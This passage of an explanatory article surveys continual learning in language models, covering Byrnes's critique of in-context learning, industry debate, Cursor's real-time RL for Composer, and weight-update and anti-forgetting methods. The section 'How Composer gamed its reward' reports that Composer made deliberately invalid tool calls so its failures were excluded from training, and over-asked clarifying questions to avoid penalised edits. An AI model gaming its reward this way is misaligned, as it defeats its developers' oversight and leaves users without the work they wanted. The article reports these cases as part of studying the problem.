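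In the other thought experiment, a model learns no linear algebra in training and then gets several textbooks on the subject in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books or develop the subject further. The ideas in linear algebra build on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. A human student spends weeks learning these ideas, and the student's brain has changed by the time they reach chapter six. The model's weights stay the same throughout, and it has only one pass through its layers to make sense of the books before it writes its next token.

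Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes proposed it. It would be expensive, because the developers would have to remove linear algebra and everything that builds on it, including much of modern physics and computing.

### Replies to Byrnes

A reasoning model could spread its learning over many passes. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. But when the model writes a token, the result of its last layer becomes an input to the first layer of the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to a million layer-steps in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits its own way of processing text, and use that explanation when it gets to matrix multiplication.

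Byrnes answers that the model's explanation is only more text. The textbooks already contain good explanations, and if the model cannot understand those in one pass, it will not understand its own either. A single token also carries far less information than the activity that produced it.

Defenders of the reply argue that stored activity from earlier tokens could partly substitute for changed weights. This helps less than it seems to, because each layer can use only what the model had computed for earlier tokens by the same depth, so the early layers of a new pass have only a fairly shallow version of everything that came before. Neither side has measured how much understanding can get through this bottleneck, and the disagreement will probably last until someone runs an experiment like the one with the textbooks.

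Another reply is that reinforcement training can make models better at learning within the context. Hattori's networks learned through changes in their activity because their weights stayed fixed for 500 trials at a time. A reasoning model's weights also normally stay fixed while it works on a problem during training. Learning early in a task which approaches work helps the model more when the task is longer.

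Only some kinds of training apply this pressure. In DeepSeek's training on maths problems, the model never received its scores or its other attempts as input, so it had no feedback to learn from while writing. A model that edits software, runs the tests and reads the error messages gets feedback partway through the task, and reinforcement can then favour versions of the model that use it well. Long tasks of this kind are the best candidates for real meta-reinforcement learning in language models. The six models in Kwon's study may have had some training like this, but they probably had little practice reading lists of old attempts with numerical scores.

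Byrnes's critics also argue that models may not need to learn much on the job because they have already learned so much in training. Byrnes partly agrees. On this view, a person who had read two billion lines of code could do a full day's programming task by recombining what they knew, without learning anything new. This prior knowledge also makes it hard to settle the dispute by looking at what models have achieved. Patel points out that a model solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, but he also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying that there is very little evidence that AI can find profound new fields of mathematics. If the model's weights stayed fixed during those 88 hours, as is usual, then fixed weights are enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Byrnes's prediction about inventing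 and absorbing new systems of concepts could still be correct.

### The public dispute over context

Outside the technical literature, people have mostly argued about whether the lack of continual learning will hold AI back. Transformer reports that in June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that developers would not solve within the next few years. His complaint is about practical work, where employers value people for picking up the many small peculiarities of a job without a training program for each one. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast a few months later. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he was puzzled that models scored so well on benchmarks yet did so badly in practical use.

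Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed. In August 2025 he said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei placed in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning and thought that the difference from human learners probably didn't matter. In another interview that month, he also doubted that continual learning was necessary at all.

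Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, went further and expected larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free". Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, sets a much higher standard and wants a system that collects its own training data from new experiences, identifies the problem it faces, and absorbs the result without overwriting what it knew. A long context window does not do the last of these. Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed want weights to change for a more general reason, which they call the big world hypothesis. In the Sequoia Capital interview, they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating.

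In June 2026, Patel still agreed with Sutskever and Sutton, and argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that laboratories were throwing away their most valuable data. Patel had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but in November began to expect AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Patel had still not concluded that context windows were enough. Patel based the new forecast on the view that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics in which models already excel, because researchers can measure whether a new training recipe works. Models that learn poorly could then speed up the research that leads to better ones.

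Replying to critics on 24 November, Patel described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". A video editor has to learn one client's taste over months, mostly from brief reactions to finished work, which is close to what the five properties describe. Patel and Amodei now disagree much more about whether a model with fixed weights could ever do that job well than about when powerful AI will arrive.

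### In-context learning and the five properties

In-context learning does best on the requirement that the change happen in the individual that had the experience. A user's correction takes effect immediately and only in that conversation, unlike an update to Cursor's shared models.

A reasoning model also responds to events in ordinary use, but mostly when they come with an explanation. An error message or a user's complaint can change what it does next. A score alone had little effect in Kwon's experiments, whereas a mouse can learn just from whether it gets water. Networks trained to learn from reward alone can do so in simple tasks with fixed weights, so the weakness comes from present language models and their training, not from fixed weights as such.

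While the correction remains in the context, it changes which steps the model takes as well as what it knows. The change lasts only as long as the text is there, so it ends with the episode and fails the stricter test of working without the note. Saving the lesson to a file can carry it into the next chat, but only as text that the model reads with the same weights.

The fast learning of the expert mice might fail this test too. A record of which spout has been giving rewards is useless once the odds have changed, so a mouse loses nothing by forgetting it overnight. The skill of following rewards did last, and the mice needed synaptic changes to acquire it at a normal pace. They had both kinds of learning in the same patch of cortex. A released language model usually has only the fast kind, along with whatever skill at using it the developers trained in beforehand.

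Byrnes and the critics disagree about whether changes can build on one another without a fixed limit. One limit is the size of the context window. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in about two million tokens, or some 25 novels, which is a lot for one project but not for a career. If Byrnes is right, a model would reach another limit well before the window was full, when understanding the next idea depends on having absorbed too many new ones.

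## Updating a model's weights after release

Changing the weights could get around both limits. A lesson stored in weights takes up no room in the context window, and the model can use it in every layer of its next pass. The lesson would also remain after the chat ends. Researchers have proposed many ways to change weights after release, but only some of them use reward. Others use what users write, agreement among the model's own answers, or errors in predicting text, and some copy a document into the weights.

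### Rewards from Cursor's users

The best-documented commercial example is Composer, Cursor's coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on the reactions of paying users. Cursor had trained Composer mainly in simulated coding environments, which copy a programmer's computer fairly well, but programmers themselves are much harder to simulate. Learning from real users avoids having to simulate them, and Cursor had already found that it worked for Tab, its smaller autocomplete model.

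Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of interaction between users and the current checkpoint. Cursor's software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and the training system uses them to calculate a change to all the weights. Engineers then run tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that the updated model hasn't unexpectedly become worse, and release it if the results are good. The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several checkpoints a day. The short cycle also keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so, because users are still reacting to the version that the next update will change.

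In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from the spring of 2026, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says that Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about something the model produced. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, points out that the model can try the same task 16 or even 128 times in a simulation, but a real user's request gets one attempt. The GRPO formula doesn't work with one attempt, because the score equals the group's mean and the advantage is always zero. Cursor must compare the score with something else, perhaps an average over many other requests, but it has not published its method. The signal is also noisy, so each update needs a very large batch.

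Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. Users kept the agent's edits in their code 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Latency, the time users spend waiting, fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures and do not say how many updates produced them. The improvements are modest, and the first two are on measures close to what the reward probably measured. Users may also keep a faulty edit because they haven't noticed the bug.

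Real-time training cannot create a useful model from scratch. Cassano says that Cursor teaches Composer to reason and use tools before release, because people would abandon a bad model and so give it no feedback. Dzhulgakov calls the training on users the cherry on top. Soni and Frank give continuing reinforcement in adults roughly the same role.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's real-time training.

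Composer often calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data.

This can happen even though nobody rewards a broken call. Suppose, for example, that a valid attempt at a hard task earns +1 one time in five and −1 otherwise, for an average of −0.6. A broken call leads to no update, so it counts as zero. Training makes valid attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all the model's options must add up to one, broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, they would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 average for a valid attempt.

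The other case was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to postpone risky edits, and the penalties that might follow, by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many questions, and the share of responses that contained an edit began to fall sharply. Engineers noticed the decline in their monitoring and changed the reward. Composer's shift away from editing resembles the "giving up" that Soni and Frank saw in simulated networks whose dopamine dips were too strong.

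Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will object, whereas a simulation simply gives a cheating model a higher score. They add that if the reward captured what users want, a higher reward would by definition mean a better model. Both hacks occurred because the reward did not capture this. But they also report that monitoring, rather than user complaints, revealed the excess of questions.

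### After SpaceX bought Cursor

SpaceX, which also owns the Grok developer xAI, has since bought Cursor. It is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continued. In its announcement of the completed sale, Cursor promises more computing power and stronger models at lower cost but does not mention real-time training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* and *Introducing Grok 4.6*, which describe how it trained later models, do not mention it either. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that by 30 November 2026 Cursor had become Grok Build, with the same software around the model.

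The company's newer models do learn from Cursor's users, but through ordinary training between releases. According to SpaceXAI's summary of its training data, engineers made Grok 4.6 by training the Grok 4.5 checkpoint further on material that included anonymised records of work in Cursor. SpaceXAI states in its model card that the test results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated. Programmers' experience with one version therefore helped to shape the next, after which the weights were fixed again.

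As of early December 2026, no leading laboratory is publicly known to continually update the weights of a released general-purpose model using data from its use. SpaceX might be an exception if it still updates Composer this way. Other companies could be doing something similar without announcing it, though frequent changes to a popular model would be hard to hide from customers who test it regularly.

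### Learning from a user's reply

Most chatbot users never give the chatbot a score, but they do write back. As the previous section described, models make good use of a written explanation while it stays in the context. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) make the effect last through self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate what it would have done with more information.

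After the user replies, the software gives the model the original request again, this time with the reply included. It doesn't need a new answer. It goes through the old answer token by token and checks how the reply changed each token's probability:

A_i = log [π_θ(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π_θ(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, y_i is the answer's i-th token, y_<i is the tokens before it, and o is the user's reply. The update makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative A_i less likely.

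Suppose a model starts a physics answer with "Multiplying", a token it gave a probability of 0.5, and the user replies that it should have checked the units. Given that reply, the model assigns "Multiplying" a probability of 0.1. The token's advantage is log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. A physical constant later in the answer might have a probability of 0.9 with or without the reply, so its advantage is zero and the update doesn't change its probability. GRPO would have given both tokens the same penalty.

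Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 user replies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9. Its scores in creative writing, maths and coding, and general knowledge also rose a little. Qwen3-4B improved more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

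Older OpenAI models had written the answers in those conversations. When the team trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from the users' reactions. Because this experiment used old logs, the team tested learning during use by having another model play a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners. A judge preferred the updated Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 exchanges and kept the earlier ones.

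An unrelated reply, such as a question about something else, gives advantages close to zero, which keeps the model from learning nonsense. But a plain "thanks" also contains no correction, so the model would learn little from it, whereas the physics student learned from praise.

### Adding a reward to the correction

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of feedback to train agents that run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work on a person's own computer. A judge model reads each response together with whatever came next, such as the user's answer or an error message. It rates the response as good, bad or neutral several times, and the majority rating becomes a reward of +1, −1 or 0. If a user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge also condenses this into a hint. The agent is then trained towards the probabilities it produces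 when it can see the hint, much as in Kleine Buening's method. The system updates the weights after every 16 samples, while the agent keeps answering requests.

Wang and colleagues tested the agent with simulated users who brought school maths problems. A student wanted answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated these preferences at the start of a session. The team counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to suit the user three times in a row.

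| What trained the agent | Sessions needed when all three users shared a model | Sessions needed with a separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |

Rewards worked better than hints on their own because every response got a vote, but only some reactions contained a usable correction. In Kwon's experiments, by contrast, a score in the context made little difference. A score that barely helps a model when placed in its context can still train the model if an update rule uses it to change the weights.

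The preferences in this study were simple. The judge of the student's homework looked for bold text and numbered lists, and phrases like "well done!" satisfied the teacher. An agent could meet these preferences without changing how it solved problems. The experiment therefore shows that a few conversations can change a model's style, which is much easier than changing how it thinks.

Real users are also less consistent. Someone who tells a model to skip the units may want a quick estimate that afternoon and a careful calculation the next day. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply from a user can imply several changes for different situations, or give no reliable reason for any lasting change. Its method tries to confine each update to the conditions where it applies. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) keeps a running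 set of guesses about what the user prefers. The model sees these guesses both when it answers and when it reviews the answer, but it sees the user's next message only during the review.

Developers already use this kind of update before release. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor's engineers inserted hints at the points where the model had gone wrong. For instance, if it called a tool that didn't exist, the hint listed the available tools, and the update changed the probabilities for that turn only. One bad call among hundreds would hardly have changed the reward for the whole task. This differs from learning on the job because the hints came from Cursor's developers rather than from whoever was using the agent, as Wang's did.

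### Turning experience into lessons

Often nobody comments on an agent's work. Dong and colleagues' Online Experiential Learning method handles this by having the model write down what it learned and then training it to work without the notes.

Their models played two small text games without being told the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. After each move, the game described what happened. Each model then read the records of its games one by one and added general lessons to a list, such as a likely rule or a strategy that seemed to work.

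The next step is consolidation. A frozen copy of the model, with the lessons in its context, acts as the teacher. The model being trained generates its own moves without the lessons, and the update pulls its token probabilities towards the teacher's. Each round uses either 1,280 or 6,400 samples. The updated model then plays more games, and the better ones provide material for the next round of lessons.

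On Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion weights started with a success rate of 7.3%. It reached 23.8% with the lessons in its context, and 31.1% after consolidation, without them. On Sokoban, a model with 4 billion weights went from 7.5% to 18.2% and then to 21.4%. When the researchers used raw Sokoban records instead of extracted lessons, the success rate after consolidation was only 7.8%, close to where it started. The Frozen Lake model gained less from lessons written by a larger model than from its own.

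These models pass the stricter test from the first section because they still play better after the notes are removed. They also used less text to decide on a move. By the third round, the small model's responses on Frozen Lake were about 70% of their original length.

Dong and colleagues call the method reward-free because it needs no numerical score. But the games still show whether a player reached the goal or fell into a hole, which is as clear a signal of success or failure as a number would be. Feedback in a real workplace is seldom so clear. If an agent writes a report and gets no feedback, the method has little to draw a lesson from, and a wrong lesson would be trained into the weights as readily as a right one.

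### Rewarding the majority answer

Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no feedback from anyone. The model answers the same question many times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached it. The weights are then updated by ordinary reinforcement learning of the kind that trained DeepSeek-R1.

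Suppose eight attempts at a problem give the answer 12 five times, 9 twice and 7 once, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The mean reward is 0.625, and the GRPO formula gives each 12 an advantage of +0.77 and each of the other three answers −1.29. If 12 is correct, the model learns to give it more reliably. If the correct answer is 9, training penalizes the two correct attempts and makes a common mistake more common.

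Training on a wrong majority answer can still help when the answers are scattered. If 12 is wrong but appears only twice in eight attempts, and the other six answers are all different, at least five of those six are also wrong and correctly score zero, so most of the scores are accurate. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of a maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2% without using the answer key. The model trained on the same questions used to test it, so the result shows how much it could improve on problems it was already facing.

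The method strengthens what a model already tends to believe. A student taught this way who was confidently wrong about units would become more confident in the mistake. The reward depends on nothing outside the model, unlike a teacher's praise or a program's failure.

### Weights that change while a model reads

Other designs change some of the weights as the model processes text, using prediction errors rather than rewards.

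In the test-time training layers that Yu Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, a layer remembers what it has read in the weights of a small network inside it. With each new stretch of text x_t, the weights W take a step of gradient descent:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η × ∇ℓ(W_{t−1}; x_t)

The loss ℓ measures how badly the small network predicts one part of the input from another, ∇ℓ is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and η is the learning rate. For example, suppose a single weight is multiplied by an input of 1 to predict a target of 2. If the weight starts at 0, the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.5 and half the squared error as the loss, the first update moves the weight to 1. When the same pair appears again, the error is 1 and the weight moves to 1.5. The layer learns to predict the target more accurately, but it gets no feedback on whether the prediction is useful.

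The layer goes back to its starting weights at the end of a text. This makes the distinction between weights and activity less clear, because the layer's memory consists of weights and changes by gradient descent but lasts no longer than the activity in a context window.

Titans, a design Google researchers published on December 31, 2024, uses a deeper network for the memory. It changes the memory more when the text is surprising, lets the effect of a surprise carry over to the text that follows, and gradually forgets older material. On a test that scatters the facts needed for an answer across a very long text, a trained version stayed above 90% accuracy at a million tokens. The largest model in the study had 760 million weights, far fewer than any leading model.

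The same group then published Nested Learning, which treats a language model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. In an ordinary model, attention adapts with every token and the other weights never change after training. The group's new design, Hope, adds blocks that learn at speeds in between. Each block updates its weights once at the end of a stretch of text, and the stretches are longer for some blocks than for others. This is closer to the brain, whose synapses also change at many speeds.

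In one experiment, the researchers put such blocks into an existing Llama 3 model, trained it on another 15 billion tokens, and had it learn to translate two rarely written languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. An ordinary model that relied on its context lost much of the first language when it met the second. The version with three speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned only one. The slower blocks had preserved something that the faster ones would have overwritten. (Other methods protect old knowledge by choosing which weights to change, as sparse memory finetuning does.)

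Serving millions of people would be expensive if each user's memory were a different set of weights. Companies now save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, and they would lose part of that saving.

### Writing a document into the weights

A more direct approach is to train the model on an important text. Training on the unmodified text works surprisingly badly. In SEAL, a method that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT described in 2025, the model first rewrites the text as its own training material, for example by listing facts that follow from it.

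The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B short encyclopedia passages and later asked questions about them with the passages removed. Training on a passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers, hardly more than no training. Adding material the model had written itself raised this to 39.7%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for writing material that led to better answers after an update, which raised the result to 47.0%.

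SEAL therefore contains two kinds of learning. The model first learns through reward how to write useful study notes, much as a student learns how to revise. Researchers supply the questions for this stage. When the model later studies a new passage, it learns by imitating its own notes, without any reward.

Doc-to-LoRA, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in 2026, updates a language model without training it on each new document. A second network takes a document as input and produces a set of weight changes for the model in one pass. These changes form a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 needs 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, so storing one for every document or user is practical.

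The second network learns in advance to produce weight changes that make the model answer as if the document were still in its context. In a test of finding one fact hidden in a text, the method was almost perfect on texts more than four times as long as the model could normally read. Answering also takes less computation, since the model no longer has to process the document for every question.

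### Knowing a fact and having a habit

Suppose Doc-to-LoRA has stored a physics textbook in a model's weights. The model can now say what a newton is without looking it up, but it might still start multiplying without thinking of units. The update only has to make the model answer as it would with the textbook in its context, and even then the model could forget to check units, as a student with an open textbook can.

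Imitation, prediction and reinforcement all change a model's weights, but reinforcement has a different objective. Learning by imitation or prediction adjusts the weights to fit a text, whatever its value, so the model learns a textbook's errors along with the rest. With reinforcement, the model tries out a way of thinking, and the update strengthens it if the results are good. The habit of checking units could spread through R1-Zero's answers without appearing in any document, provided the answers that included it were more often right.

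If a note such as "always check the units" changes a model's behaviour when it is in the context, self-distillation can make that change permanent. Dong's players learned strategies as well as facts this way. But the consolidation step doesn't test whether a strategy works, so only the next round of games can show that a lesson was wrong.

Brains probably need both kinds of learning too. In Herd and colleagues' account, reward trains the choice among thoughts but not the cortex that proposes them. Test-time training layers and Titans look more like continued learning in the cortex. They could give a model new things to think of during use, but on this account something else would still have to teach it when to think of them.

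### Weight updates and the five properties

| Method | Reward from ordinary use | Outlasts the episode | Changes which thoughts the model selects | Builds up without a fixed limit | Happens in the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's real-time training | Yes | Yes | Yes, in coding | Unknown | No |
| Learning from users' replies | Yes in OpenClaw-RL; otherwise from corrections | Yes | Shown mainly for style | Tested for up to 1,500 exchanges | Yes, with a private copy |
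| Online Experiential Learning | In part, through descriptions of outcomes | Yes | Yes, in small games | Tested for a few rounds | Possible |
| Majority-answer rewards | No | Yes | Yes | Unlikely without outside feedback | Possible |
| Test-time training layers, Titans, Nested Learning | No | Only if someone saves the changed weights | Mostly adds information | Untested over long use | Yes |
| SEAL and Doc-to-LoRA | No | Yes | Mostly adds information | Doubtful | Possible |

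Almost every method retains what the model learned after an episode better than in-context learning does, which is the main reason to change weights. The hardest criterion to assess is whether learning builds up over time. A method that works for 1,500 exchanges may fail after a million if each update slightly damages an earlier one. This happened on a small scale with SEAL, where the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it studied later ones.

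Cursor's loop is the only one in the table that has learned from large numbers of real people at work. Composer still learns in batches, and its weights stay fixed between checkpoints. A programmer who corrects Composer in the morning might be using a new version by the afternoon, but that one correction would have almost no effect on it.

The personal methods can adapt one copy to one user after a few dozen exchanges, but the users in those experiments were language models, each with a single wish that stayed the same unless the researchers changed it. Pooling also has an advantage, since Wang's agent learned faster when three users shared it. A new employee likewise learns from colleagues' mistakes as well as their own.

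Something between the two may be the most practical next step. Jackson and colleagues wrote that Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. A company's programmers would then train a model suited to their own habits. Jackson and colleagues also expected the loop to slow as agents took on longer tasks, because a user who returns only every few hours gives feedback less often. That feedback would, however, cover a finished piece of work instead of a single edit.

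## Keeping old skills while learning new ones

A version of Composer for one company would have to learn that company's habits without losing its general programming skill. SEAL's trouble with earlier passages was a small case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new makes a model lose an earlier ability. This forgetting happens because many abilities depend on the same weights.

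### One weight, two tasks

Suppose a network answers question A with the value of a weight w, and question B with the sum w + v. The right answers are 1 for A and 3 for B. The network has already learned A, so w = 1 and v = 0, and its answer to B is 2 too low. Gradient descent on B divides the correction between the two weights, because the answer depends on both. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight rises by 1. The answer to B is now right, but the answer to A has gone from 1 to 2.

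The tasks do not conflict, since w = 1 and v = 2 would answer both correctly. The network missed that solution because it had no examples of A to correct w while it learned B. If training then alternates between A and B, each round removes a quarter of the remaining error on A, and after ten rounds the answer to A is about 1.06. Researchers use the term "replay" for mixing old examples into new training. Replay could not preserve both skills if the network had only w, because no single value could answer both questions and learning one would always damage the other.

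Sharing a weight also helped. B's error started at 2 instead of 3 because the network had already learned something useful from A.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed the same thing in a language model with two million weights. It learned to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and add modulo 1000. Each time it learned a new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. When the researchers had the model write examples of the old tasks before each new one and mixed them into the training, it forgot nothing.

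### How brains protect old learning

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain solves this problem with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores a new experience quickly and keeps it fairly separate from others. The cortex learns slowly, in overlapping patterns that capture what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus then replays the new experience to the cortex, mixed in with older ones, much as the training above alternated between A and B.

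Later work revised the idea that the cortex must always learn slowly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues found that rats which already knew where to find several flavours of food could learn the locations of new flavours in a single trial. Two days later, they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember those locations. McClelland, McNaughton and Andrew Lampinen offered an explanation in 2020, based on simulated networks. A network can quickly learn the parts of a new lesson that fit what it has already learned. It must learn the rest slowly, interleaved with older material, but mainly material that is similar. For example, a student learning about units of pressure might need to revisit force and area, but not an unrelated subject such as French.

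Much of the replay seems to happen during sleep. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton found that cells in the hippocampus that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany such replay, and the rats did worse at learning a maze. These experiments concern memory for places, so they do not show that sleep protects a habit of thought.

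Synapses have some protection of their own. Joseph Cichon and Wen-Biao Gan reported in 2015 that when mice learned two ways of running on a treadmill, the tasks usually strengthened synapses on different branches of the same neurons. When the researchers silenced a type of inhibitory cell, the two tasks affected the same branches. Learning the second task then weakened synapses that the first had strengthened, and the mice got worse at the first task. This closely resembles what happened to w.

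A brain can also treat a changed situation as a new one. Pisupati and Niv (2022), in *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*, give the example of a shopper who knows the quickest way to the cookies. Building work then closes the aisle, and the shop moves the cookies. A shopper who overwrites the old route must relearn it when the work ends, but one who stores the new route in a separate context can reuse the old one.

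The learner must decide when a situation is different enough to count as new. Models of this process often start with a preference for few contexts. In a common version, the chance that the next experience belongs to a new context is α / (n + α), where n is the number of past experiences and α sets how readily the learner adds contexts. With α = 1, a student who has had 19 physics lessons starts the next one expecting a new context with 5% probability. A surprising lesson can quickly raise that probability.

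Researchers know less about what protects old learning in the striatum, where the gating account places learning from reward. In Gurney's simulated rat, old learning survived in synapses that were inactive in the new surroundings. In 2013, Laura Bradfield and colleagues found evidence of a more active safeguard. Working with rats, they disrupted signals from part of the thalamus to cells in the dorsomedial striatum that release acetylcholine, a chemical messenger. The rats could still learn which action earned which food, but when the researchers swapped the foods, the new learning interfered with the old.

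Different parts of the striatum may retain learned values for different lengths of time. Hyoung Kim and Okihide Hikosaka found in 2013 that one end of the caudate in monkeys tracked the values of objects whose rewards kept changing, while the other end responded to values that had stayed the same over days of training. This separation could let recent rewards change some choices without overwriting older values. Kim and Hikosaka did not test the gating of working memory.

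### What the protection costs

Protecting old learning helps only if the old situation comes back. An animal that has learned to fear a sound will gradually stop reacting if nothing bad follows it, but the fear can return long afterwards. Pisupati and Niv interpret this as a sign that the memory stayed intact, tied to the old context. They describe similar proposals that some anxiety in people comes from protecting memories of outdated threats too well, and that relapse into drug use comes from protecting early associations with the drug. The opposite error, applying an old lesson too widely, may contribute to depression and post-traumatic stress disorder.

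Habits can also persist after they stop being useful. Rats that have pressed a lever for food often enough will keep pressing it even after researchers make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. Henry Yin and colleagues found in 2004 that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum did not form this habit. The evidence in people is weaker. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to create such habits through extra practice had failed.

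Repetitive negative thinking may be a habit of the same kind. Edward Watkins and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema argued in 2014 that if a person often dwells on problems when in a low mood, the mood alone can come to trigger the dwelling, whether or not it helps. Relief from avoiding something worse, or a feeling of getting closer to an answer, could reinforce this habit. In a study by Bas Verplanken and colleagues, people who described their negative thoughts about themselves as more habitual tended to have more symptoms of anxiety and depression nine months later. But a questionnaire cannot show whether reward has strengthened a thought or the thought returns because its cause is still there. No one has traced such a thought to dopamine or to a changed gate.

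Skills also fade without practice. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found large losses after a year without use, with greater losses on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. A student may well check units less reliably after a long summer. A model with fixed weights doesn't lose skills this way, so an unchanged copy of R1 will be as good at competition maths in ten years as it was at release.

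### Why the source of the answers matters

Many researchers blame forgetting in language models on supervised training, in which a model imitates answers from another source. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They trained dozens of copies of a three-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, chemistry or tool use, with a range of settings, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The copies trained with GRPO kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the supervised copies could match them on the new task only by losing some earlier abilities.

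Their explanation is that reinforcement works with answers the model already gives. Imagine a question with two correct answers. The model gives the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1, and is wrong half the time. In the ideal case, reinforcement removes the wrong answers and leaves the correct ones at 0.8 and 0.2, in the same proportion as before. If the examples for supervised training all use the second answer, the model ends up giving only that one. Both versions are always right, but imitation has changed the model more. KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, puts a number on the change:

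D = sum over answers of new × log(new / old)

It comes to 0.69 after reinforcement and 2.30 after imitation.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot about everything else. Calculated this way, it accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network, and 96% with old and new swapped. In the language models, the second version accounted for 71%. When they trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to minimize the divergence, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement. On this account, staying close to the original model protects old abilities, and reinforcement happens to encourage this.

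Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found striking differences in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights.

| New task | Training method | Change on the new task (points) | Average change on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Supervised | +25.2 | −27.8 |
| Following instructions | GRPO | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | Supervised | +11.1 | −38.5 |
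| General knowledge | GRPO | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Supervised | +25.5 | −36.4 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | GRPO | +60.4 | +0.5 |

They also credit on-policy data, though in their experiments the link between divergence and forgetting did not always hold. Supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones. Answers written only once, by the original model, were not enough.

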